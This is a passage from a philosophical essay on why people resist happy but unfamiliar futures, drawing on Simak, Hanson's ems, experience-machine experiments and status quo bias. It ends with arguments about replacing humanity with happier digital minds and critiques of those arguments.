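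Simak's next story, "Paradise", follows the social consequences of this choice. Fowler eventually returns to tell everyone else. A politician named Tyler Webster begs him to keep quiet, because he foresees that people will leave one by one and humanity will end. Webster considers killing Fowler but can't do it. Almost everyone then goes to Jupiter, and intelligent dogs inherit the Earth. Webster objects to the combined effect of the departures, not to any single one, and it is hard to see whom he could hold responsible.

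*City* won the International Fantasy Award, but the award doesn't show how many readers would have followed Fowler or stayed with Webster. Simak wrote in a later foreword that the stories were partly a protest against war and mass killing, and partly a wish. His disappointment in humanity may have made it easier for him than for most people to imagine leaving it.

### Societies of digital people

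In "Chaser 6", a short story by Alicorn, everyone is digital. Karnofsky explains in *Utopia links* that each person can make copies of themselves, called threads. A thread may be fixed in a mood that suits what it is doing, such as gardening or studying, and a "memory weave" gives every thread the memories of all the others. One person can therefore study with perfect concentration and work in the garden during the same afternoon, then remember doing both.

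To like this world, a reader has to accept life without a biological body. They may find it harder to accept that a person can be in several places and frames of mind at once, and that people set their moods in advance. Setting a mood is a little like taking soma, but people in the story choose a mood to suit an activity, whereas Huxley's citizens take the drug to escape what they feel. Karnofsky enjoyed the story and predicted that some readers would see a utopia and others a dystopia, but he did not count how many saw each.

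The economist Robin Hanson describes a much harsher digital society in his nonfiction book *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run working copies on computers, then applies standard economics and other social science to predict how the copies, or "ems", would live. Ems are digital minds in the sense used here, since Hanson expects them to have experiences, as their human originals did.

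Because copying is cheap, employers who want another good lawyer can copy the best one instead of training a new one. The supply of workers grows until wages fall almost to the cost of running the hardware. Employers prefer the most productive minds, so most ems descend from perhaps a few hundred humans. They work for most of their waking hours and typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Some copies are made only for a job that takes a few hours, then end or retire to a slower speed. Ordinary humans live at the edge of this economy, mostly off their investments.

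Hanson nevertheless claims that most ems would find their lives worth living. Poor ems would not be hungry, ill or cold, because a comfortable virtual office costs very little. They would be copies of unusually capable people who liked to work. He also observes that most humans in history lived near subsistence and were apparently glad to be alive, so low wages alone don't show that ems would be miserable.

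Some reviewers were not reassured. The Guardian ran Steven Poole's review under a headline that described this future as "horrific". In a 2016 review on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander conceded that an ancestor with traditional values would be as horrified by the present as he was by the ems, and that a utilitarian would struggle to condemn a world of people who are truly happy to work eighteen hours a day. But he pointed out that *Brave New World* also has full employment and enough food, and that people value more than material security. Ultimately, he wanted to defend his values almost no matter what because they were his, even if they were provincial and arbitrary.

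Hanson himself makes the comparison with ancestors, in reply to people who recoil from the ems' world. He wants readers to understand that world on its own terms before judging it, as they might with a foreign culture. This is a sound warning against trusting a first reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong.

Selection also weakens the ems' own testimony. If only minds that are content to work get copied, ems would report contentment whatever the work was like. That contentment would be real, and a hedonist would count it in full, but on other accounts of well-being it matters whether the life offers anything besides work. Hostile reviewers may also have disliked the kind of population Hanson describes rather than digital minds as such. He describes a great many lives that are worth living but not superb, and in experiments by Caviola and colleagues, people disliked that combination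 even when everyone was human.

### Good societies that would shock us

Alexander and Hanson both assume that a good future could look appalling to people today. Yudkowsky turned this idea into a writing exercise in *Building Weirdtopia* (2009). He begins by observing that utopias and dystopias both confirm what their authors already believed, as when a libertarian imagines a utopia with free trade or a dystopia with regulators. A weirdtopia is a third kind of society, one that offends the author's sensibilities but is arguably better than the utopia.

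His worked example is about science. In the utopia, everyone understands evolution and Newton's laws, and the public adores great scientists. In the dystopia, governments ban research and cranks dominate public debate. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprise. They pursue it intensely in private, and join groups with frightening initiation rituals to learn a truth about the universe. People may know only the basics, but everyone has personally made revolutionary discoveries.

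This society would dismay most scientists and presumably have worse medicine, but someone who thinks discovery is one of the best parts of life may see the point of a world where everybody gets to make discoveries and nobody reads the answer first. Yudkowsky left readers to invent weirdtopias for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind. One reader proposed an economy in which wealth is shameful because it is a kind of cheating, and people admire those who can live safely and comfortably on their wits with very few goods. Another suggested choosing a leader at random and never telling them. Officials would follow this person, note anything that sounded like a decree, and enact it after the term ended. Several contributions were merely weird, and one reader remarked that Yudkowsky's sexual utopia already seemed like a weirdtopia to him.

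Yudkowsky warned that not every existing sensibility is mistaken, and that not every idea that fits the pattern is good. These warnings matter because the exercise doesn't test whether a shocking society is better. If shock counted in its favour, a writer could defend any shocking society. At most, the exercise can separate a reader's first reaction from their considered one, by giving them a reason to approve of something they initially disliked.

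The humans in *Three Worlds Collide* have legalised non-consensual sex and regard earlier attitudes to it as quaint, a detail that backfired with some readers. One commenter saw little difference between a culture that had changed this much and one that had given up romantic troubles. This is awkward for readers who favour the True Ending, because the humanity that the crew save is already an unfamiliar civilisation. Readers who still side with it may be responding to the word "human", or to its jokes, quarrels and heartbreaks, more than to any similarity in values.

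UtopiaBench, a website launched in 2026, collects written descriptions of the future and ranks them with scores for how good the future is, how specific the description is, and how plausible it is. Its creator thinks that people worried about AI have written many detailed stories of disaster and too few of success, and that a shared picture of a good future could help bring it about.

The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which ratings rise and fall with the results of one-to-one comparisons. In the standard version, a text rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. Comparing pairs suits futures quite well, because it is easier to say which of two is better than to give either a mark out of ten. But the scores only rank the texts against each other, so one would come first even if they all described mediocre worlds.

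At launch, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged new entries, though people could also vote. The early rankings therefore mainly reflected the model's preferences. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes Claude, ranked first. The site's creator said that the essay was not a great vision of utopia and that neither the AI voting nor the list of entries was very good yet. He had included the AI votes to get the site started and expected a handful of human voters to outweigh them. One commenter wanted to remove the AI votes. Another suggested asking whether the judge would like to live in the society without knowing which member they would be, which would at least prevent a society that is a paradise for only a few from winning.

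With enough human votes, the site could show whether people consider strange futures worse or only less likely, because it scores goodness separately from plausibility. It would also need entries describing futures that are equally happy but differ in strangeness, and volunteers are unlikely to write those by chance.

### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky gave the standard warning against treating fiction as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), two years before he wrote about the Superhappies. He complains that people who hear about advanced AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. A screenwriter makes up each detail, often because it is exciting, and has to commit to one course of events, whereas an honest forecaster would give a range of probabilities. Even people who know that a story is invented may start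 from it when making predictions and adjust too little.

His warning is about using stories to predict what will happen. Using them to learn what people value is less obviously a mistake, because readers' reactions to invented aliens are real. But the author's choices also affect those reactions. Yudkowsky introduces the Superhappies with an unsolicited pornographic film and shows their true form as writhing shapes that hurt to look at. More readers might have sided with them if they had resembled dolphins. He has also said that he wrote the novella to illustrate points about ethics. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* noticed that he agreed with the author more after reading it, and took this as a sign of manipulation rather than good reasoning.

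Experiments support that worry. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, found that readers who became more absorbed in a story expressed beliefs closer to those it implied. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. So a reader who finishes *Brave New World* with a low opinion of engineered happiness may have got some of that opinion from the book.

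Plots create a more systematic bias. A story needs something to go wrong, so a society where nothing does is hard to write about. Karnofsky had this problem when readers asked him for fiction that would give them a feel for utopia. For a world that keeps some competition and envy, he could recommend television series about baking contests, choirs and football teams, whose characters have troubles but are rarely short of food or in danger. For his calmer world, he could suggest little beyond comedies with unusually nice characters. This may be part of why imagined utopias so often seem dull and alien, as he had argued elsewhere. A commenter on UtopiaBench went further, arguing that if engineers could rewrite what minds find rewarding, the best future would be unbroken bliss without games, adventures or romance, and that authors add these only because bliss is dull to read about. Many people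 would call that future a disaster, for the same reason that they would stay out of an experience machine. But he is right that novelists have a reason to want conflict that people living in a good society may not have.

Hanson suspects that readers share it too. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, he says that people praise peace, justice and comfort when they describe an ideal world, but that their allegiance to it is "paper thin" and they really crave fights in which they might rise above others. If so, a survey would overstate the appeal of a peaceful civilisation, and people's excitement at a war story would be a better guide to what they want. The evidence for this is weak, though, because many people enjoy stories about things they don't want more of in real life, such as murders.

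A moral dilemma may also be a bad time to ask people what they care about. A commenter on *Three Worlds Collide* suggested that when a hard choice threatens people's strong moral convictions, they defend them just when they ought to be examining them. In the True Ending, readers have a few hours of story time to choose between letting aliens alter humanity and burning a planet. There is no deadline in "Desertion", and the reader slowly discovers the better life along with Fowler, through a smell, a sound and a conversation with his dog.

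A survey respondent who reads that some minds are "far happier than any human" has to imagine that happiness unaided, and may picture a vacant smile. Simak's story describes what the happiness is like, which a questionnaire item can't do. A reader who was sure that nobody would trade a human body for a Jovian one may find that the idea no longer seems absurd, but might have been unmoved by the bare statement that Lopers enjoy themselves. Surveys could therefore understate how attractive an unfamiliar life would seem to someone who understood it. However, a skilled author could also make a bad life seem attractive.

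Researchers could give different readers different versions of the same story. Some would read the Superhappies' offer as Yudkowsky wrote it, and others a version without the infants. Each version could also be tested with a right to refuse the offer. If most readers accepted only when they could refuse, their objection was to the coercion. If most still refused a painless life that harmed nobody, they would need to explain what purpose they thought pain served.

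## What the responses reveal about the values people want kept

People might resist a happy but unfamiliar future for at least five reasons. They may object to harm to existing humans, favour their own species, doubt that humanity's successors would be happy, prefer whatever is familiar, or value goods other than happiness, such as truth, freedom, relationships and challenge. For example, someone who refuses a painless life that harms nobody may believe that pain has a purpose, or may just be used to a life with pain in it.

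A person can have several of these reasons at once, but each predicts that a different change to the question would win people over.

| Reason for resisting | What should make people more willing to accept the unfamiliar future |
|---|---|
| Harm to existing humans | Nobody kills, expels or overrules them |
| Species partiality | The happy newcomers are human |
| Disbelief | People become convinced that the happiness is real |
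| Familiarity | The strange way of life is already the normal one |
| Lost goods | The newcomers also have truth, freedom, friendship and challenge |

People's complaints about the Superhappies' coercion show that harm matters to them. If harm were the whole explanation, they would mind the end of humanity less when nobody died of it, but in the extinction experiments people were if anything more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. The experiments don't show how people would feel if a whole generation freely chose to have no children.

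Species partiality predicts that people will side with humans even against beings with equal minds and equally good lives. *Humans first* supports this, although the results from its alien scenarios suggested loyalty more than a belief that humans are worth more. Many AIMS respondents wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, which counts against species partiality unless people think an enhanced human is no longer one of us.

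Disbelief, familiarity and lost goods are harder to tell apart, because a question about blissful digital minds usually involves all three. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a better test of them. The person who enters it remains human and hurts nobody, so the other two reasons hardly apply.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) tried to rule out the easy reasons for refusing a machine that supplies any experience a person wants. Its users float in a tank and believe everything is really happening. Every two years they come out briefly to choose their next experiences from a large library. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs them outside.

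Nozick expected readers to refuse the experience machine, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people designed.

In a later version from 1989, he added an example closer to a choice about the future. Few parents would wish their children a life of great satisfaction that rested on deceptions the children never discovered, with friends who privately sneered at their work and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful. He also imagined a machine that gave everyone the same illusion, so that they at least shared a world. He found this less objectionable, but still objected to it.

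Philosophers have mainly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents this version of the argument as the most convincing: most people would refuse the machine even though life inside would be more pleasant, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. The argument works only if most people would actually refuse and no other explanation for their refusal is better.

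Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (about 84%) preferred reality to the machine. The students also had to explain their choice, which gives some idea of how much disbelief contributed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the description, such as doubting that it would deliver the promised bliss.

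Disbelief was common, but it can't explain the result. If we leave out the third of the 66 refusers who expressed it, about 22 people, 44 of the remaining 57 students still refused, or 77%. The reasons people write down may not be their real ones, and some may have felt uneasy first and looked for a justification afterwards.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people much in keeping to the terms of a thought experiment. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested the claim that expert philosophers are immune to such errors. Among those who chose reality over the machine, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people ignored part of the description or added something to it. One philosopher wrote that he or she could not ignore a husband and son, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside.

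### Reversing the choice

Status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it is the present one, is a more serious alternative to Nozick's explanation. Everyone who considers his offer already lives outside the machine, so people may turn it down because they prefer to keep the life they know. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students were paid with either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although the items were assigned at random and about half the students should have preferred the other one.

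One cause of this bias is that people give more weight to losses than to gains. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, says that people value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose that the extra pleasure of the machine is worth 150 points to someone and contact with reality is worth 100, so the machine is better on these values. If losses count double, a person who lives in reality compares a gain of 150 with a loss of 200, and stays out. A person with the same values who already lives in the machine compares a gain of 100 with a loss of 300, and stays in.

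In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested how much people care about reality by asking them to imagine that they were already living in a simulation. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. If people care mainly about reality, they should say yes.

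De Brigard gave three versions of the story to 72 American undergraduates, 24 in each group. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. When the story didn't describe real life, a little under half did. In another version, the man warns that life outside is not at all like the life you have known, and 59% chose to stay.

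The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, a figure that comes from the prison version. It is weak evidence of how much people value either reality or familiarity, because people would want to avoid prison anyway. The Monaco result is much stronger evidence, because half of the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, apparently to keep the one they already had.

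Still, people may stay in the machine for the sake of their parents and friends, because unplugging would mean losing them, or at least the only versions of them they have ever known. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011. He also surveyed people in two countries, not only students, and 71% chose to stay when leaving meant starting life afresh in reality. The reversed case shows that people don't put reality above everything else, but it doesn't show whether they stay out of love for the familiar or for particular people.

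### A choice for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. In his 2014 study, a stranger named Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will forget having chosen. Participants ignored the effects on other people and said which option would be best for Boris.

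About 55% of participants chose the machine for a stranger whose life had been split between it and reality, compared with 16% who would enter it themselves in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 points of this roughly 40-point rise to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving the stranger a split life. The last change is the purest measure of status quo bias, and its effect is fairly small. In an earlier run of the experiment, it raised support for the machine from 48% to 60%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

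The Boris case does not show that people care only about pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone might think reality is good for Boris and still advise him to enter the machine because it is so much more enjoyable. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 (90%) chose the real life.

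Participants had no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. But people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Familiarity is also unlikely to explain the result, since Boris knew both lives equally well. This result is the best evidence in these studies that people value something besides how a life feels.

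However, a preference between equally happy lives may be very weak, because someone who gives reality the slightest weight, or merely thinks it might matter, will choose it if they can do so without giving up any happiness. Together, the two Boris studies suggest that most people value contact with reality, but that about half would trade it for a much more enjoyable life. The comparison is rough because Weijers asked students, Rowland recruited from an online marketplace, and they described the machine differently.

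Weijers presented experiments about relationships at a workshop in 2018. He offered 140 American adults a place in a machine that gives vastly more enjoyable experiences, and 42% said that accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. They could never meet their family and friends again, but each machine would supply enhanced versions of the people its user had lost. In this group, 68% said that accepting would be best for them.

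| The choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Leave your real life for the machine (Nozick's case) | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris, when the machine is far more enjoyable | About 80 students | 55% |
| For Boris, when both lives are equally happy | 81 adults | 10% |
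| Leave your real life for the machine (2018 version) | 140 adults | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have left | 101 adults | 68% |

These workshop results never went through peer review, but the jump of 26 points is large. Weijers took it to mean that much of reality's appeal comes from other people. That would support the explanation from lost goods, since pleasant experiences can't supply friendship with a real person. But a world that everyone you know has left is no longer familiar, so the change also removed the status quo. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer participants a new town full of real people they would come to love, and see whether acceptance of the machine fell again.

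There is less evidence about freedom. In the earlier run of the Boris study, people in the machine really made their own decisions, while in the later run they only felt as if they did. Support for the machine was about 60% in the earlier run and 55% in the later one. One would expect such a drop if people value real freedom, but it could easily be due to chance, and the students in the two runs came from different years.

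In a study summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill makes people feel much happier, but they still see the real world and meet real people. More people will evidently accept artificial happiness if they can keep the rest of their lives, though some may also have accepted the pill because it is a far more ordinary object than a tank.

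De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still doubts that refusals show a love of reality. He suggests people may also dislike the risk, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. That example is weaker than it looks because other people control the characters in Second Life, so its users have real friends and real conversations in an artificial place.

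The same distinction applies to the digital future. Digital minds could know exactly what they are, talk to each other, and do original mathematics, so running on a computer need not deprive them of truth or company. If people reject the digital future because they picture each mind alone in a private dream, a fuller description might change their minds. It would do less to change their view of the opening case, where the digital minds' lives lack other goods too.

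The machine experiments also mostly test judgements about what is best for one person, and people may want more for a civilisation. Nozick thought most of us would prefer a life that grows steadily happier to one that grows steadily less happy, even if both contained the same total happiness. People may judge histories in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this. If they do, a million years of constant bliss could seem to lack the improvement that a troubled human history can have.

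### Who counts as happy

Everyone in these debates assumes that participants understand "happy" as the researchers do. Psychologists usually mean that a person has many pleasant feelings and few unpleasant ones, and is satisfied with life, but ordinary speakers seem to mean something more.

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues investigated this in five studies, published in 2017 as *True Happiness*. They described people who felt good and were satisfied with their lives, but whose lives were either morally good or morally bad. An invented example would be two cheerful nurses, one who is devoted to her patients and one who steals from them. Participants were less willing to call the immoral people happy. Academics, including some who study happiness, made the same distinction.

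Phillips and colleagues tested whether participants were reluctant to call a bad person happy because they secretly doubted that the person felt so good, or because they wanted to believe that wrongdoers get what they deserve. They found evidence against both explanations. They also found that moral value affected how participants used the word "happy" in a way that other kinds of value did not, so a wasted life does not count against being happy in the way a wicked one does.

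Fan Yang, Joshua Knobe and Yarrow Dunham extended this work to children in 2021. Children as young as four judged bad characters to be less happy than good ones, even when all of them felt good. Whether a character was clever made no such difference. In a further study, Chinese speakers responded similarly, so the effect is not specific to the English word "happy".

These findings complicate the explanation that respondents doubt the digital minds would feel happy. A respondent who says the minds "wouldn't really be happy" may doubt that computers can feel, or may accept that the minds feel wonderful but think they live badly. If the minds took the Earth by killing ten billion people, many respondents would probably refuse to call them happy for that reason alone. A researcher who excluded these respondents for rejecting the stipulation that the minds are happy would be excluding a moral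 judgement.

If only moral failings make people less willing to call a mind happy, most people should agree that idle but harmless digital minds with no music or families are happy, and then say that happiness isn't enough. Researchers could test this by asking separately whether the minds feel good, are happy, and have good lives.

### Half as much jealousy

Studies of strangers and machines can show that familiarity affects people's choices on average, but not whether a particular person's own objection to some future is biased. Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this.

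The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity would make things worse. They should then consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be worse, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best possible, and they should explain why. When a quantity can take many values, few of them are that good, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present amount happened to be one of them. Without a good explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

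Bostrom and Ord used the reversal test to defend raising human intelligence, but it applies equally to emotions. Suppose someone is vaguely disappointed by a future society just like ours except that its members feel half as much jealousy, because the people there seem a little flat. Almost nobody would like a society with twice as much jealousy as ours either, so anyone who rejects both changes needs a reason to think the present amount is right.

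They might answer that evolution set it. In reply to a similar argument about intelligence, Bostrom and Ord say that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which need not make anyone's life better, and that we no longer live as our ancestors did. Jealousy may once have helped people keep a partner, but that is no reason to think the present amount is best for couples today.

A better answer is that jealousy comes with love, so a drug that halved jealousy might also weaken love. This is a real risk, but someone who gives this reason is no longer defending jealousy for its own sake, and should be happy with the change if love survived it. Someone who instead insists that jealousy is valuable in itself, because it shows how much another person matters, needs to explain why half as much jealousy would not show this well enough.

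Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with objections to the change itself, such as the difficulty of adjusting to it. Suppose today's level of jealousy is 100 and a pollutant in the water is about to double it. Doctors have a treatment that permanently halves jealousy, which would bring it back to 100. Most people would surely want the treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, and jealousy begins to fall towards 50. Should anyone put the pollutant back to keep jealousy at 100?

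If that sounds absurd, then a society with half our jealousy is apparently acceptable, and the original objection was probably more about change than jealousy. A critic could say that people in the story have had years to get used to the treatment. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar reply about intelligence and doubt that the difference could matter enough.

The test becomes less decisive as the change gets larger, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a high point than a narrow one. Repeating the jealousy argument could take us from 100 to 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on towards a society without jealousy. Someone who accepts the first step may reasonably stop at a later one if they think a little jealousy does some good. But they can't easily defend the claim that the level we started with is exactly right.

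Being human, having a language and having a history can't be turned up or down like quantities, so the reversal test can't judge the digital future as a whole. It can only examine one feature at a time, and a society that changed fifty features at once might be bad even if each change looked fine alone. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that defenders of the present have a reply that Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

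### When attachment is reasonable

Even someone who fails the test may reasonably reply that they love what they have. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) opens with the story of New Coke. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its old recipe with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers were furious because they wanted to keep the old drink, not because they disliked the new taste. It is far from obvious that they were mistaken.

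Nebel argues that status quo bias can be fully rational. Many economists hold that people's reasons come from their preferences and that no preference is irrational in itself, so they have little basis for condemning a preference for the status quo. Giving people more facts wouldn't necessarily remove this preference, because it appears even when people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about what they have.

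Other philosophers think that preferences should reflect what is actually valuable. Nebel replies that it can be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist over slightly better ones that might replace them, a view close to G. A. Cohen's defence of conserving what has value. The reason to favour them is that they are valuable and would be lost, not merely that they are part of the present arrangement, and this reason would disappear if they did not exist.

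Bostrom and Ord allow that the students who kept their mugs may have grown fond of them, which need not be irrational. They object when people treat their fondness as evidence that the thing is better. A person can therefore prefer the human future out of attachment without making a mistake, as long as they don't conclude from their attachment that it is the better future.

This defence works best for things that people know and would lose, such as a language, a landscape or a circle of friends. It works much less well for a human civilisation half a million years from now, because nobody alive is attached to its members and it may have kept none of the languages or customs that people love today. Digital minds might keep more of these, for example by still speaking Portuguese and singing old songs.

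## Philosophical arguments over replacing humanity with happier beings

Someone who loves human life can reasonably prefer the human future, but the digital future might still be better, and it might still be true that someone ought to bring it about. Some philosophers believe both claims. The simplest argument that the digital future is better starts with the case of replacing a single person.

### One human for ten happier beings

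Suppose the resources needed to support one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. Under the principle of beneficent replacement, any population containing a happy human would be better if it contained these ten minds instead of the human and were otherwise the same. The principle compares two possible populations and isn't a claim about whether anyone may kill the human to get from one to the other.

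If the human's well-being is 1, the ten minds have a total well-being of 10 × 100 = 1,000. We can then repeat the exchange many times in a world of 100 such humans.

| Exchanges made | Humans | Digital minds | Total well-being | Average well-being | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 50,050 | 91.0 | 5,050 |
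| 99 | 1 | 990 | 99,001 | 99.9 | 9,901 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

If each exchange is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the world with no humans is the best of them all.

Prioritarians think that extra well-being matters more when it goes to people who have little of it. The last column shows one way to express this, by taking the square root of each individual's well-being. The total still rises with every exchange, although a mind at 100 now counts ten times as much as a human at 1 instead of a hundred times. It would rise even if well-being beyond the human maximum counted for nothing, because ten beings at that maximum would still outweigh one.

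Shulman and Bostrom think numbers like these could become possible. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". Nozick had called such a being a "utility monster" and used it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes to such a being, and several don't require happiness more intense than any human has felt. Software is cheap to copy, and a digital mind needs no housing, transport or medicine. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so each month would need to be only about eight times as good as a human month to reach the 1,000 in the table.

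They also consider which size of mind would produce the most well-being from given resources. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the most efficient choice is a vast number of tiny minds, perhaps with experiences no richer than an insect's. If it grows faster, the most efficient choice is a few giant minds. It would be a coincidence if the best size were roughly human. Someone who accepts replacing humanity because they imagine ten cheerful citizens for every human may feel differently about a billion tiny, happy minds.

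The philosopher Derek Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction and devote the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives than ours. Shiller holds that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He thinks we may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including traits that would make their lives better than ours. Nobody would have to be killed, since people could stop having children.

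Shiller's argument needs only the modest idea that a huge benefit to later beings can outweigh a small loss to us. It doesn't require us to maximize anything, which makes it harder to dismiss than a purely utilitarian argument, but it depends heavily on the loss being small.

### Rejecting the exchange

Denying that "better than" is transitive would do little to block the argument, because the world without humans is also better than the original world when we compare the two directly by total or average happiness. To block it, one must deny that the exchange is an improvement.

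Strong person-affecting views hold that one world can be better than another only if it is better for some particular person. The ten digital minds wouldn't otherwise have existed, so the exchange doesn't make them better off. The two worlds can't be equally good either, for the reason Broome gave in his example of the fifth person. These views therefore have to treat the two worlds as incomparable.

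Strong person-affecting views have an implication that is hard to accept. Parfit imagined a society choosing between using up its resources and conserving them. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people exist. Those born into the depleted world have mediocre lives, but they would never have lived at all under conservation, so depletion isn't worse for them. On a strong person-affecting view, it therefore isn't worse in any way. Weaker versions avoid this result by also giving weight to total or average wellbeing, but they can then favour replacing humanity too. Even the strong view implies only that replacement is no improvement, not that anything is lost.

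Group prioritarians do say so, and they appeal to no value except well-being. They start from cases such as a plan to build a shopping mall on the last habitat of some polar bears. Each year, the mall would give 1,000 humans one extra unit of well-being each, while the habitat gives 100 bears five units each, so building the mall would increase total well-being by 500 units. Many people would still keep the bears. Group prioritarians explain this judgement by claiming that well-being adds more to the goodness of the world when it goes to a group that has little of it overall, though people who make the judgement may instead value biodiversity.

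In the simplest version, we take the square root of each group's total well-being and add the results. Let humans have *x*% of all resources and produce *x* units of well-being, while digital minds have *y*% and produce 1,000*y*. The best split is the one that maximizes

√(1,000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100.

The best split is *y* = 1,000*x*, where moving a little of the resources either way gains nothing. Humans then get about 0.1% and digital minds get the rest. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the human share would be about 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom suggest as a compromise. With logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half, however efficient the digital minds are.

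Both formulas favour keeping humanity, but the square-root formula does so only barely. Its best split scores 316.39, while giving the digital minds everything scores 316.23. By that measure, wiping out humanity would make the world about 0.05% worse, so almost any other consideration could outweigh the loss. Under the logarithmic formula, a group that has nothing contributes minus infinity, so extinction is infinitely bad. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, and it is hard to see what would justify one curve over the other except how much one already wants to keep humans around.

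The theory also has to say what counts as a group. If a single group has 1,000 units of well-being, the square root is about 31.6. If someone oppresses the bald half just enough to make them a separate group, each group has about 500 units and the square roots add up to nearly 44.7, so the theory seems to imply that oppression improved the world. Defenders can avoid this by saying that worlds with different groups are incomparable, which also removes any reason to create digital minds. But then creating a group by oppressing people doesn't make the world worse either, which is almost as hard to believe.

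Many people would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they think morality isn't only about producing the best outcome. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the problem remains once digital minds exist, even on this view. Suppose a government pays humans and digital minds the same basic income. If digital minds can copy themselves in minutes, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to live. To prevent this, the government must either favour humans or limit how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think limits could be fair, since we would surely impose them on humans who could produce a baby every few minutes.

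### Siding with humans

Bernard Williams doubted that we should begin by asking which world is better from no particular point of view. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006 after his death, he imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They have studied our history and concluded that things will never go better in this part of the universe until they remove us. Williams doesn't try to prove them wrong, and he thinks the only question left is whose side you are on.

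He has two main reasons for thinking it's all right to answer "ours". The first is that nothing matters to the universe. People who say that humans have cosmic importance are mistaken, but so are people who think they have discovered that we lack it, because there was never any cosmic ranking. We matter to one another, and our ethics grew out of that. The second is that partiality to humans differs from racism. "He's a human being" is a good reason to help a stranger, whereas racists have rarely been content with "he's white" and have usually added false claims about everyone else's intelligence or character.

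But members of any group can ask whose side you are on. A racist who gave up the bogus science and said he just preferred his own race would be more honest, but his racism would be no more acceptable. Shulman and Bostrom urge anyone tempted to privilege humans to look at how people once defended oppressing other humans, and to ask whether they are about to do the same to digital minds. Williams needs to explain why loyalty to humanity is acceptable when loyalty to one's race is not. Humanity is the widest loyalty most of us have ever needed, but that is a weak defence once there are other minds to consider. As with the rescuers in *Humans first*, the same appeal to loyalty would entitle the aliens to side with aliens, so it can't show that the human future is better.

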